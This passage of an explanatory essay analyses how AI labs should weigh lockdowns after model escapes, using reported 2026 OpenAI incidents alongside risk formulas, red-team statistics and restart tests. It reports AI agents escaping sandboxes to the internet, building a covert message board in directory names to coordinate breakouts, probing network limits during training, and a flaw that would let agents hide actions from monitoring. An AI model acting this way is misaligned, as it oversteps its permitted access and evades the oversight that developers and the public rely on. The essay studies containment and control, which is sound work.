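Training had not prevented the attempt either, even though OpenAI's reward system already penalized this behavior correctly. The penalty may have made such attempts rarer, but a lab can't rely on it to prevent them.

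Kahn concludes that the earlier security improvements were insufficient, and OpenAI acknowledged "a gap in our controls over network restrictions." The company paused its most capable models again, then resumed training in October with internet access barred, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The restrictions in place by September had still made an escape less useful to the model and much faster to detect, but they did not seal the sandbox or ensure that an alert would end the run.

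### Why one more layer may add little

After July, OpenAI planned to protect its research systems with several overlapping, independent controls, so that the failure of one would not let an agent out. How much this helps depends on whether the controls really are independent.

Suppose a lab has two safeguards that each fail 10% of the time, and an agent escapes only if both fail. If the failures are independent, the probability of an escape is

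0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01, or 1%

The second safeguard has cut the risk tenfold. Now suppose that 4% of the time, a shared cause disables both safeguards at once. It could be a wrong setting that both rely on, or a network service that the engineers forgot when they designed each of them. Each safeguard still fails 10% of the time in total. In the other 96% of cases, each must therefore fail separately with a probability *q* such that

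0.04 + 0.96 × *q* = 0.10

This gives *q* = 6.25%. The probability that both fail is then

0.04 + 0.96 × 0.0625² = 0.044, or 4.4%

That is more than four times the risk with safeguards that fail independently, although testing each safeguard alone would show a 10% failure rate in both cases. The table adds a third safeguard with the same failure rate, which the shared cause also disables.

| Number of safeguards | Risk if failures are independent | Risk with a shared cause |
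|---|---|---|
| One | 10% | 10% |
| Two | 1% | 4.4% |
| Three | 0.1% | 4.02% |

Each added safeguard reduces risk by less than the one before, even when the safeguards are independent. The second removes nine percentage points of risk and the third only 0.9, though the third may slow research just as much. With the shared cause, the third removes less than 0.4 points, and adding more safeguards of this kind cannot bring the risk below 4%. If the lab kept two safeguards and halved the frequency of the shared cause, the risk would fall to about 2.4%, a reduction more than five times as large as the third safeguard's.

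The percentages are for a single attempt, but persistent agents make many. If every attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, 100 attempts have a 63% chance of producing at least one escape. But if the sandbox doesn't change between attempts, repeated attempts only help the agent find a usable gap that already exists. Real sandboxes probably fall in between, since engineers keep changing them and can open new gaps by accident.

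The September 20 incident looks more like the example with a shared cause. OpenAI's August plan included separate network controls at the sandbox and around the cluster, yet a single unguarded service let the model out. Either the second layer did not cover this workload, or it had the same gap. OpenAI has since described two independent layers of blocking for that route. They will help much less if both take their settings from the same list or depend on the same team to remember the same exceptions.

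AI models could themselves become a shared cause of safeguard failures. OpenAI expects models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models. If closely related models design a sandbox, test it and monitor the agents inside it, they may all overlook the same weakness. A lab could reduce this risk by using outside testers or a different company's model for at least one of these jobs, but that would give outsiders access to sensitive systems.

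Testing the safeguards together is the most direct way to find shared causes of failure, which separate tests can miss. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that in October the company had its strongest models attack its new offline training environments, and that the models still found weaknesses.

An extra safeguard is more likely to help if it works differently from the existing ones. On September 20 the network filter failed, but the monitor raised an alert because it was examining the model's behavior. Monitoring uses computing power continuously. A working automatic stop would barely slow researchers until an alert triggered it, and on September 20 it could have ended the escape more than two hours sooner.

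## Working out how much slowdown to accept

During a lockdown, a developer should keep tightening restrictions as long as the expected harm each further step prevents per week is greater than the value of the research lost. To apply this rule, the developer has to express both in one unit, usually dollars. The estimates will be rough, but writing them down shows which ones most affect the answer.

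### The break-even slowdown

Suppose a restriction lowers the weekly probability of a containment failure by Δ*p*. A failure causes an average loss *L*, and a week of research at full speed is worth *V*. The restriction then avoids expected harm of Δ*p* × *L* a week, while a research slowdown of *s* costs *s* × *V*. The two sides are equal at the break-even slowdown:

*s* = Δ*p* × *L* / *V*

The numbers in this example are invented, and later examples reuse them. A restriction cuts the weekly probability of a failure from 3% to 1%, a fall of two percentage points. The average failure causes a loss of $1 billion, and a week's research is worth $200 million. The restriction therefore avoids 0.02 × $1 billion = $20 million of expected harm a week, which is 10% of the value of the research, so the lab should accept a slowdown of up to 10% in exchange for the restriction. If the average loss were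 $10 billion, the same restriction would avoid $200 million of expected harm a week, which would justify even stopping research completely.

Some restrictions also make each failure less harmful, for instance by stopping the agent sooner. If the restriction in the example also halved the average loss to $500 million, expected harm would fall from $30 million a week to $5 million, and the break-even slowdown would rise to 12.5%.

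The break-even figure is a ceiling, and a lab may be able to get most of the same gain with much less slowdown. The table compares four levels of restriction, again assuming a $1 billion loss.

| Restrictions | Weekly failure probability | Slowdown | Expected harm per week | Research lost per week | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3% | 0% | $30m | $0 | $30m |
| Close indirect routes to the internet | 1.5% | 3% | $15m | $6m | $21m |
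| Also approve every workload by hand | 1% | 8% | $10m | $16m | $26m |
| Stop all research | 0% | 100% | $0 | $200m | $200m |

Closing the routes and approving every workload together cost $16 million and avoid $20 million in losses, so the package passes the test. But the approvals account for $10 million of the cost and avoid only $5 million in losses, so the lab would do better without them. A lab that evaluates its lockdown only as a whole can keep expensive rules that add little, because a cheap rule in the same package provides most of the benefit.

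With a $10 billion loss, the totals become $300 million, $156 million, $116 million and $200 million. The approvals are now worth having. Stopping everything is better than doing nothing but still worse than the approvals.

### What a week and a failure are worth

A lab usually still gets the results of delayed research, only later. Suppose a new model will earn $50 million a week until a better one replaces it. If the model comes out two weeks late and its replacement arrives on time, the lab sells it for two fewer weeks and loses $100 million. If the replacement is also two weeks late and no rival fills the gap, the lab earns most of the same money two weeks later. The amount a lab loses from a week's delay therefore depends heavily on how close its competitors are.

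The average loss is even harder to estimate, because a few very bad failures can dominate it. If 99 failures out of 100 cost $10 million each and the other one costs $100 billion, the average is about $1 billion. A lab would have a 90% chance of seeing only $10 million failures in its first ten. It could easily conclude that the average was $10 million, which would cut the break-even slowdown from 10% to 0.1%.

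Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in September that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents might be able to take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers. He put the potential damage at hundreds of billions of dollars, according to *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Downes, 2026), a commentary on Amodei's essay of the same name. Amodei described this as a worry and gave no probability. But if just one failure in 300 caused $300 billion of damage, that would add $1 billion to the average loss per failure.

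### Moving costs and substitute work

A restriction can also have one-off costs, such as the engineering time needed to move workloads into new environments. If the move costs *M* and the restriction lasts *T* weeks, the break-even slowdown becomes

*s* = (Δ*p* × *L* − *M* / *T*) / *V*

Spread over a 26-week restriction, a $60 million move costs about $2.3 million a week and lowers the break-even slowdown from 10% to 8.8%. Over a four-week restriction, it costs $15 million a week and lowers the break-even to 2.5%. Rebuilding workloads for a restriction that will soon end is therefore rarely worthwhile, and pausing them may cost less. Once the lab has paid for the move, it should ignore that cost when deciding whether to keep the restriction.

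Substitution can reduce the research slowdown, as it seems to have done at OpenAI in August, but the substitute work can itself lead to a containment failure. The model that escaped on September 20 was trying to identify a blogger, a task few people would have listed as dangerous.

Suppose that without substitution the restriction slows research by 10%. It costs $20 million a week in research and $2.3 million for the move, and avoids $20 million of harm, so it narrowly fails the test. Now suppose substitution cuts the slowdown to 4%, but the substitute work raises the weekly failure probability by half a percentage point. The restriction then costs about $10 million and avoids $15 million of harm, so it passes. If the substitute work instead raised the probability by 1.5 percentage points, the restriction would avoid only $5 million of harm and fail again.

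### The first week after an escape

Just after an escape, the lab often doesn't know whether the model still has a way out. Suppose it thinks there is a 30% chance that the route is still open, in which case another failure within a week is 90% likely. If the route is closed, the weekly probability is only 1%. The overall probability is

0.3 × 90% + 0.7 × 1% = 27.7%

For a $1 billion loss, the expected harm is $277 million, while stopping all research for a week costs $200 million. Stopping is worth it even though the route is probably closed, and would be if the chance of an open route were anything above about 21%.

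A week later, investigators may know whether the route is closed. If it is, the remaining expected harm is $10 million a week, which justifies a slowdown of at most 5%, and every further week of full stop wastes $190 million. Uncertainty therefore favors a strict first response that the lab reviews within days, since the lab can restart a run it stopped unnecessarily but cannot undo an attack on another company.

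A 30% chance would not have been especially pessimistic for OpenAI in July, because its first repair of the package server had failed within two days.

The stop will only be short if the investigation makes progress. If nobody learns anything in the first week, the lab's estimate is still 27.7%, and the same calculation justifies stopping for another week. In the example, finding out a week sooner that the route is closed saves $190 million, far more than the $4 million to $15 million of computing time that OpenAI used to search its logs.

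### The Gordon–Loeb model of security spending

Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb analyzed a similar choice in *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (2002). In their model, a company decides how much to spend on protecting a set of information. Each additional dollar lowers the probability of a breach by less than the one before. The company should stop when the last dollar avoids one dollar of expected loss.

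For the two broad families of curves that Gordon and Loeb examined, the best level of spending never exceeds 1/*e* (about 37%) of the loss the company would expect if it spent nothing. To see why there is a limit, suppose a company expects to lose $40 million without protection, and spending *z* million dollars reduces the expected loss to 40 / (1 + *z*/10) million.

| Spending | Remaining expected loss | Total cost |
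|---|---|---|
| $0 | $40m | $40m |
| $5m | $26.7m | $31.7m |
| $10m | $20m | $30m |
| $20m | $13.3m | $33.3m |

The best choice is $10 million, a quarter of the original expected loss. On this curve the company should never spend a larger share than that. If it expected to lose $160 million, the best choice would be $30 million, or 19%. If it expected to lose $10 million or less, it should spend nothing.

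For a lab in a lockdown, the spending is mostly lost research. In the earlier example, the lab expected $30 million of harm a week without restrictions. The Gordon–Loeb limit is 37% of that, about $11 million a week, or a 5.5% slowdown. Closing the indirect routes costs $6 million, which is under the limit, but adding the approvals raises the total to $16 million, which exceeds it. The lab can make this check without knowing how much each restriction helps, because it only needs the expected harm without restrictions and the value of its research.

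But the limit depends on assumptions that fit containment badly, such as the assumption that the first dollar helps most. Suppose a sandbox has two open routes and a persistent agent will find either one. Closing one route costs $15 million and achieves nothing, while closing both costs $30 million and avoids the entire expected loss of $40 million. The lab should spend 75% of the expected loss, about twice the limit. Jan Willemson showed in 2006 that the limit can fail even under Gordon and Loeb's original conditions, with an example that required spending 50% of the expected loss. After slightly relaxing those conditions, he found examples that required close to 100%.

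Gordon and Loeb also treat the number of attacks as outside the company's control, but a lab runs the agents that might attack, so it can prevent all attempts by stopping them. In their 2002 model, more spending never makes a breach more likely, whereas a strict rule at a lab can make one more likely if enough researchers bypass it.

The model doesn't apply to the worst cases, because Gordon and Loeb excluded catastrophic losses. The 37% limit is most useful for restrictions against modest and fairly well-understood failures. In those cases, a slowdown far above the limit suggests that the lab either chose a restriction that slows research too much or is worried about a larger loss than it wrote down.

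### Losing the lead to less careful rivals

So far, *V* has been whatever the lab thinks a week of research is worth. Many disagreements about slowing down are really about this number, and some people think it should be much higher because rivals keep working during the delay.

Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, argues that AI companies can lower risk by taking burdensome steps, such as more monitoring or a delay when something looks dangerous, but that they need a lead to do so. Decker adds that if the leading companies paused, the others would catch up and everyone would take more risks. Mechanize, an AI company, sponsored the post, though Decker says the views are independent. Anthropic has made a similar point, and Downes reports its remark that a pause by one lab "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider discussion that is needed.

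In a comment on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Roger Dearnaley puts numbers on this argument. Dearnaley imagines an 80% chance that things go right if Anthropic moves quickly and a 60% chance if another company in the race does. Losing the lead would then add 20 percentage points to the chance of disaster. If a two-week lockdown raised the chance of Anthropic losing the lead by one percentage point, it would raise the chance of disaster by 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.002, or 0.2 percentage points.

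The lockdown also prevents some escapes. In the main example, it lowers the probability of an escape over two weeks by about four percentage points. It reduces the overall chance of disaster only if more than 5% of the escapes it prevents would have been disastrous. So with these numbers, the argument about rivals is a good reason not to impose a lockdown when nearly all the escapes it would prevent are harmless.

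The weakest number is the one-point effect on who leads, which nobody has measured. Amodei says the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, expects Anthropic to have less than a month of lead to use for safety. Losing two weeks would use up a large part of that lead. But rivals often have to slow down as well. Dearnaley notes that OpenAI lost about as much time to safety problems this autumn as Anthropic has now given up. Another escape would also cause delay, as it did in September when OpenAI had to pause again.

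Every lab can also make this argument, since each can think of its rivals as less careful. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) calls this situation a prisoner's dilemma, in which each lab gains by continuing but all would be better off if they stopped together.

Some supporters of speed want to build a lead now and use it to work on safety later. Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, attributes one such plan to the writer Scott Alexander. Under it, careful companies would build dangerous AI as far ahead of the others as possible, then improve its safety until just before their rivals catch up. Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, objects that in practice this is the same as racing for dominance. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, acknowledges part of the problem, writing that "being ahead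 also accelerates the field."

In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026), the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving replies to the rivals argument by defending pauses that are limited or conditional. The company moves its staff to alignment and product work during the pause, and resumes training if others do not follow. Irving also warns that a conditional pause requires companies to act on ambiguous evidence about their rivals, which they seldom do. A lockdown avoids some of this difficulty because its end can depend on repairs inside the lab. The lab can also keep it short enough to give up little of its lead.

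### Anthropic's six-week delay

In November 2026 Anthropic moved the start of pretraining for its next generation of models from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve the models' alignment and the protection of their weights. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that no incident prompted the decision and that Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January. The delay is therefore not a lockdown in the strict sense, but it is good evidence of what a lab loses in a six-week hold.

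Amodei called the delay "very substantial" because the leading companies are so close. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development, estimates a much smaller delay. Lifland (2026) reports in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that dangerous capabilities arrive a median of two to three days later in the group's model. Lifland thinks this slightly underestimates the delay.

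Two to three days is 5% to 7% of six weeks. Lifland points out that Anthropic's other research and development continues, so the next training run can presumably use what researchers discover in the meantime. If a week's research is worth $200 million, stopping everything for six weeks would cost $1.2 billion, while losing two to three days of progress would cost $57 million to $86 million. A lab that multiplies the length of a pause by the value of all its research could overstate the cost more than tenfold.

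Amodei and Lifland can both be right, because they are measuring different things. Customers may wait six weeks longer for the next model even if dangerous capabilities arrive only days later, and a rival could win some of those customers in the meantime. There is little sign that investors expected a large loss. Anthropic's shares, which had been trading for less than two weeks, rose about 8% in early trading on the news, according to a Reuters report relayed by Parekh (2026) in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*. But investors were also reacting to the rest of Amodei's essay, which asked Congress to slow the whole industry.

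Another commenter under StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the delay was real, since Anthropic might have just finished pretraining some models and been about to use its processors for later stages of training anyway. Outsiders can't rule this out. The staff moves are harder to explain as part of the normal training cycle. Constantin reports that more than 100 technical employees, including several of the most senior people in capabilities research, are moving to alignment, security and safeguards, after dozens moved in recent months.

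Anthropic also announced that it will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research aimed at making future models more capable. Amodei calls this an experiment and wants a law to require a longer wait, initially perhaps 60 to 90 days.

According to Lifland, a 14-day wait would matter more than the six-week delay if Anthropic kept it up throughout the period when AI is rapidly speeding up its own development. In the group's model, full automation of AI research then comes a median of about two weeks later, and automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. With a wait of 60 to 90 days, the delays are about two months and three and a half to five months, respectively, though Lifland says these longer-wait figures are highly uncertain. A wait presumably has a larger effect because it recurs with every new model and takes away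 the researchers' best tool each time.

Olle Häggström, a critic of Anthropic, considers 14 days absurdly short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he assumes that six more generations of models separate the start of rapid self-improvement from the point where Anthropic can no longer stop its AI. Six waits of 14 days would delay that point by at most 84 days. The delay would be shorter if other research continues during each wait, as the AI Futures Project expects.

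### When slower progress is a benefit

The break-even formula treats all lost capability research as a cost. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that AI companies need to improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm has time to keep up. If that is right, some of the slowdown is a benefit to the public. Let *B* be the value to the public of having a week's capability progress arrive later. The formula becomes

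*s* = Δ*p* × *L* / (*V* − *B*)

If *B* is $100 million, the break-even slowdown in the main example doubles from 10% to 20%. As *B* approaches *V*, any restriction that reduces risk at all becomes worthwhile. If *B* is larger than *V*, the lab should slow down whether or not a model has escaped. This is roughly Lifland's position, since the AI Futures Project wants an early pause in AI research and development and then an attempt to negotiate an international slowdown. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the group has proposed delaying superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, until 2040.

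A single lab's lockdown contributes very little to a delay on that scale. If delaying dangerous capabilities by a week is worth $100 million to the public, and each week of a pretraining hold delays them by only 5% to 7% of a week, then each week of the hold is worth $5 million to $7 million. Wanting a long slowdown is therefore only a weak reason to favor stricter lockdowns. Rules that cover every lab, or that limit how AI speeds up research, would slow progress far more.

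The estimate also weakens the argument about rivals. If a six-week hold delays progress by only a few days, it gives competitors little chance to take the lead. Counting a lockdown as both a serious loss in the race and a serious delay to dangerous AI is inconsistent with the estimate, so anyone who does so needs to explain why the estimate is wrong in both cases.

A slowdown also harms patients if it delays medical progress. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and writes that his own father died of a disease that doctors could cure just a few years later. And the extra time helps only if people use it well, for example by closing an escape route rather than just leaving processors idle. In Fortune (2026), Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who cofounded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, says companies need to use that time for serious preventive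 controls, which he thinks are still missing.

### Harm that the lab does not pay for

A lab that does this calculation will tend to count only the losses it expects to pay. Suppose $200 million of the $1 billion average loss falls on the lab and the rest falls on companies and people outside it. The lab would then break even at a 2% slowdown, although the full loss would justify 10%. Anyone who wants the lab to act in the public interest needs to know which losses it counted.

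In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) thinks this conflict is unavoidable. He argues that Amodei's moral concerns and self-interest cannot be aligned, and observes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's sale of shares to the public. Lifland similarly would rather give the government power to block dangerous training than trust companies to weigh risks and benefits for everyone else.

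One reply is that courts can make the lab pay. Amodei wants AI companies to remain liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, though he says liability alone will not ensure safety. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that liability is vital but insufficient because the incentives don't align. Damage of several hundred billion dollars could exceed what a court could collect, since a company cannot pay more than it has. A careful lab may also owe nothing, even when its model does great harm.

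The lab's accounts also leave out much of the benefit that outsiders get from its research. If a week's research is worth as much to the public as to the lab, *V* doubles to $400 million, and the break-even slowdown with all losses counted is 5%. However, the public probably loses less than the lab does from one lab's delay, because people can use a competitor's model in the meantime. Counting everyone's gains and losses would therefore usually justify a stricter lockdown than the lab would choose.

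In 2015, Gordon, Loeb and two colleagues added outside losses to their model and found that this raises the best level of spending by at most 37% of the expected outside losses. The result relies on much the same assumptions as the original, so it too is of little use for catastrophes.

### Safety research and the case for more verification

A lockdown can also delay the research that would prevent the next escape. Kahn quotes Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, as writing that the strongest argument for quickly training much smarter models is "the need to build defensive systems." In terms of the formula, a lab that loses such research gives up the research's ordinary value and is also more likely to have later failures.

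But Pachocki also writes that confidence in safety has to limit how fast companies scale up their models, and Kahn finds the two positions hard to reconcile. The strength of the objection depends largely on which research a restriction delays. If a lab can run its defensive work in the first secure environments it builds, as OpenAI tried to do in August, the lockdown may delay that work by days and capability training by weeks. The objection is stronger when the defensive work needs the model that escaped.

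Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, argues that the labs should put far more resources into checking their work. He says 10% to 20% of Nvidia works on design and 80% on verification, checking that a design does what it should. He thinks the labs have roughly the opposite ratio. According to Zinner, Huang would not be surprised if proper testing increased tenfold the computing power needed to develop a model.

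Dina (2026) reports in *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%* that Huang puts the risk of AI ending the world by 2030 at zero, so his position is not based on a fear of catastrophe. He regards containment failures as ordinary engineering problems that a company solves by finding the cause and improving its process.

Suppose a lab spends 80% of its resources on capabilities and 20% on verification. If it reverses the ratio without growing, capability work falls by three quarters. If that work is worth $200 million a week, the cut costs about $150 million a week. Even if the extra verification eliminated the 3% weekly risk in the earlier example, it would pay for itself only if the average failure cost at least $5 billion. To keep the same amount of capability work at the new ratio, the lab would need four times its present resources and sixteen times as much verification.

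Nvidia, which sells the processors that labs would use for this testing, would profit from the change. Its own ratio may also be a poor guide. Chip designers check a design thoroughly because nobody can rewire a finished chip, and they have a detailed specification to check it against. AI developers have no complete specification of how a model should behave, so the same effort may find fewer of the faults that matter. On the other hand, the example leaves out benefits that can offset the effort spent on verification, such as better products and fewer interrupted training runs.

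Huang's point about verification applies better to the July attack than his best-known advice to the labs, which is not to ship products they cannot control. The attack began in an internal test, so that advice would not have prevented it, but OpenAI could have tested the package server before it gave agents access to it. A lab can increase verification gradually without adopting Nvidia's ratio. It can start with the environments where its most capable agents run, and stop when a further increase would no longer prevent enough harm to justify the added slowdown.

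## When restrictions can be lifted

Just after an escape, a lab may be right to stop almost everything because it doesn't know whether the model still has a way out. Later it has to decide what evidence it needs before starting again. A *restart test* is a condition that the lab must meet before a restricted workload resumes. The table compares five restart tests, which labs often combine.

| Restart test | What passing it shows | How it can fail |
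|---|---|---|
| Fixed date | Only that time has passed | The repairs may be unfinished, or the lab may have finished them weeks earlier |
| Repaired cause | The known escape route is closed | Agents find another route, or the lab has misunderstood the cause |
| Clean red-teaming exercise | These attackers did not escape in this number of attempts | Later agents are more capable, work together, or attack something the exercise left out |
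| Accepted safety case | Reviewers found the argument and evidence convincing | One of the assumptions is false |
| Staged return | The workloads restored so far have not led to an escape | The lab restores the safest workloads first, so their record is weak evidence about the rest |

A fixed date is the easiest test to announce but the least informative. OpenAI instead tied its July restrictions to repairs, keeping strict controls in place while it resolved the vulnerabilities, according to a summary by the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026). OpenAI had relied on much the same test two weeks earlier, and that test had failed.

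### The restart of early July

After OpenAI's package server failed in early July, staff found plug-ins that could run commands and an unauthorized user account. Both were signs of an administrator-level takeover, according to OpenAI's technical report. The repairs included removing a shared login from new workloads, and cybersecurity evaluations resumed on July 7.

On July 8 agents reached the internet again through a separate, previously unknown flaw. They also rebuilt their message board. The old board consisted of files that agents wrote using the shared login. On the new one, they put their messages in the names of directories. According to OpenAI's timeline, they created these directories with requests that needed no login. Removing the shared login was a sensible repair, but it could not prevent agents from building the new board.

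The responders had fixed a compromised server but had not dealt with a group of agents that were helping one another get out, because the leaders of the response did not know how important the message board was. The model was also part of the cause, because OpenAI had trained it while the old board and the unintended internet access were available. During one training run that contributed to the model, agents increasingly inspected network settings and probed the limits of their tools, and the training reinforced this behavior. Rebuilding the server did not undo the effects of that training. After an escape during training, a lab has to find out whether the model has learned to look for ways out, as well as whether the last one is closed.

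A lab can also describe the cause too narrowly. In late September, OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, said that the known escapes belonged to one cluster of activity in May and June. They involved the same few models and flawed testing procedures that OpenAI has since dropped, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes an interview in MIT Technology Review. That may well explain the earlier cases, but the September 20 escape happened months later, in a training sandbox, under the new restrictions.

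The lab also needs to specify what "repaired" means. While testing its defenses that autumn, OpenAI found a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data-compression tool, that could let attackers run their own code on affected systems. Brotli's developers had fixed the underlying fault in the source code in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but BNN Bloomberg reports that they released no new version at the time. Anyone running the released version therefore remained vulnerable for months.

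In a separate pilot review, METR and Redwood Research found several vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers it had patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. A good test of whether the cause has been repaired would require the fix to be running on the systems in question and an independent party to have tried to defeat it there.

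### The pause after September 20 and the October restart

OpenAI announced its second pause on September 25, five days after the escape. The pause covered training, evaluations and any other use of its most capable models with tools, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment*. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time* that, before ending the pause, OpenAI had to have "validated that the gap is resolved" and done more red-teaming. A spokesperson gave MIT Technology Review a vaguer condition, that the company be confident in its additional safeguards. Outsiders have no way to check that confidence, although they could in principle check whether the gap is closed.

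OpenAI also abandoned the run in which the escape happened and planned a new one with further alignment improvements. Zinner points out that the reward signal had already penalized the escape correctly, so there was no obvious fault in the scoring to fix. Abandoning the run wasted the computing power already used on it, but it was more cautious than OpenAI's choice in early July, when it repaired the server and kept testing the same model.

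During the pause, OpenAI used its strongest models to attack the offline environments it had built for training and evaluation, according to its October 23 post. The attacking agents found ways to escape hardened virtual machines, reach the internet, and communicate between tasks that should have been isolated. After July, OpenAI had removed many of the models' connections to the internet but had kept some for metrics, logs and login checks. The agents found flaws in almost all of these services that gave them limited internet access, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI恢复最强AI模型训练，但切断互联网防止意外* (2026), a Chinese article based on Bloomberg's reporting.

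OpenAI patched the flaws, tightened its network rules and informed the vendors. Training resumed on October 1, eleven days after the escape and six days after the company announced the pause. BNN Bloomberg gives no separate date for resuming the evaluations and other tool use that OpenAI had also stopped.

After the restart, OpenAI kept one restriction, which bars frontier training from the internet until the company judges its safeguards sufficient. 凤凰网 reports no end date. The restriction made the restart easier to justify, because the tests only had to show that models could train safely offline.

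The exercise was useful partly because it found many flaws, but each one was also a reason to expect more. A lab can estimate how many remain by having two teams search separately. Suppose one team finds 20 flaws and the other finds 15, with 10 on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's flaws, so it probably found about half of all the flaws, which suggests a total of 30. Together the teams have found 25, leaving about 5. If only 3 flaws were on both lists, the estimated total would be 100, with 68 still to find. The estimate is too low if both teams find the same easy flaws and miss the same hard ones, which may well happen if the teams are closely related AI models.

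The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) restarted in the same week. It had paused its riskiest cybersecurity evaluations after the incident it disclosed in August. Before resuming them, it committed to tighten control of internet access, add live monitoring, and reassess how it designs evaluations. On October 1, AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reported that the institute had made all three changes and could resume most evaluation activity.

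AISI named its conditions in August, which made it harder to accept weaker ones later, once the delay became a burden. But the conditions, as AISI summarizes them, describe work to do without setting a result it must achieve. A lab could meet such a condition with live monitoring that misses half of all escapes. A stricter condition would require the monitor to catch, say, 95 of 100 staged escapes.

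### How much a clean test shows

Suppose that after the last repair, a red-teaming exercise finds nothing. If each trial has the same probability *p* of an escape and the trials are independent, the probability that *n* trials are all clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the escape rate is the value of *p* that would make a clean result only 5% likely:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

For large *n*, the solution is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. So after 300 trials without an escape, the escape rate could still be 1%, or about 100 escapes in 10,000 runs.

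| Clean trials | 95% upper bound on the escape rate | Escapes this would allow in 10,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 6,300 |
| 30 | 9.5% | 950 |
| 300 | 1% | 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

The first row applies to early July. After OpenAI rebuilt the package server, three attempts to reach outside addresses failed, but those failures were almost no evidence that the repair would last.

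Anthropic's first review found three incidents in 141,006 evaluation runs, or about one in 47,000. A random sample of 300 of those runs would have contained none of the incidents about 99% of the time. At that rate, a lab would need about 141,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one incident.

Red-teaming trials are more informative than ordinary runs because the agents in them are trying to escape. Suppose the trials show that at most 1% of attempts succeed. If only one ordinary run in 1,000 makes a serious attempt, the lab should expect at most 0.1 escapes in 10,000 runs, compared with 100 if every run made one. This estimate holds only if the lab knows how often ordinary agents try to escape, and if those agents are no better at escaping than the ones in the trials. How often they try can also change quickly. In July, more than 90% of the agents active on the message board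 during the attack soon joined in.

The lab can combine a clean result with what it believed beforehand. In the earlier example, it thought there was a 30% chance that an escape route was still open, in which case a failure within a week was 90% likely. Suppose a red team that would find an open route 80% of the time finds nothing. The chance that a route is open falls to

(0.3 × 0.2) / (0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7) = 7.9%

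The weekly probability of a failure is then about 8%, down from 27.7%. With an average loss of $1 billion per failure, the expected harm is about $80 million a week. A full stop costs $200 million a week, so the lab should end it, though it may keep cheaper restrictions.

If the red team would find an open route only 30% of the time, the same clean result leaves $215 million of expected harm a week, and the lab should stay closed. The lab can measure how good its red team is by planting flaws in a copy of the environment and counting how many the team finds.

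### Why the trials are rarely independent

The 3/*n* rule fails when agents share discoveries. Suppose a lab tests agents one at a time, wiping the environment after each, and the true escape rate is 0.1%. In 10,000 runs, about 10 agents would escape. But if escaped agents can leave instructions for the others, the first escape will come after about 1,000 runs on average, and most of the remaining 9,000 agents can follow. A red-teaming exercise should therefore include groups of agents that try to cooperate, as OpenAI's did during the September pause, when agents looked for ways to communicate between tasks. However, a group of 300 cooperating agents counts as one trial in the 3/*n* calculation, not 300.

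Repeating a test in the same sandbox configuration also adds less evidence than it seems to. A lab might run 30 trials in each of ten configurations. If each configuration either has a hole that any agent would find or has none, the 300 trials amount to only ten independent observations. If all ten are clean, up to 26% of all configurations could still have a hole.

Models also improve, and RL improves them during the run itself, so a test result from the start of a run may not hold at the end. Suppose the escape rate is 0.1% at the start and doubles five times before the end, reaching 3.2%. A test with 300 trials would find no escapes 74% of the time at the start and almost never at the end. The lab should repeat the test on versions of the model saved during the run, and again whenever it puts a more capable model in the same environment.

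### Safety cases and staged returns

A test that finds no problems covers only what the testers tried. A safety case can also cover the monitoring, the emergency stop and the model's tendencies. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published three days before the October restart, proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as they are in aviation or nuclear power.

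Reviewers can accept a safety case that is wrong. If a case depends on ten independent assumptions, each 98% likely to be right, the chance that all ten are right is 82%. Writing the assumptions down helps mainly because the lab can then test each one separately. In September, OpenAI's case assumed that the model could not reach the live internet. If OpenAI had attacked the environment as thoroughly before the escape as it did during the pause, it might have found that this assumption was false.

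A restart case should also state what happens after an alert, since on September 20 the automatic stop failed and staff took hours to end the run. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it, and also halts the output if the system goes down. This would remove most of the delay after a decision, but people would still have to decide to stop the run, and in September they were unsure whether to do so.

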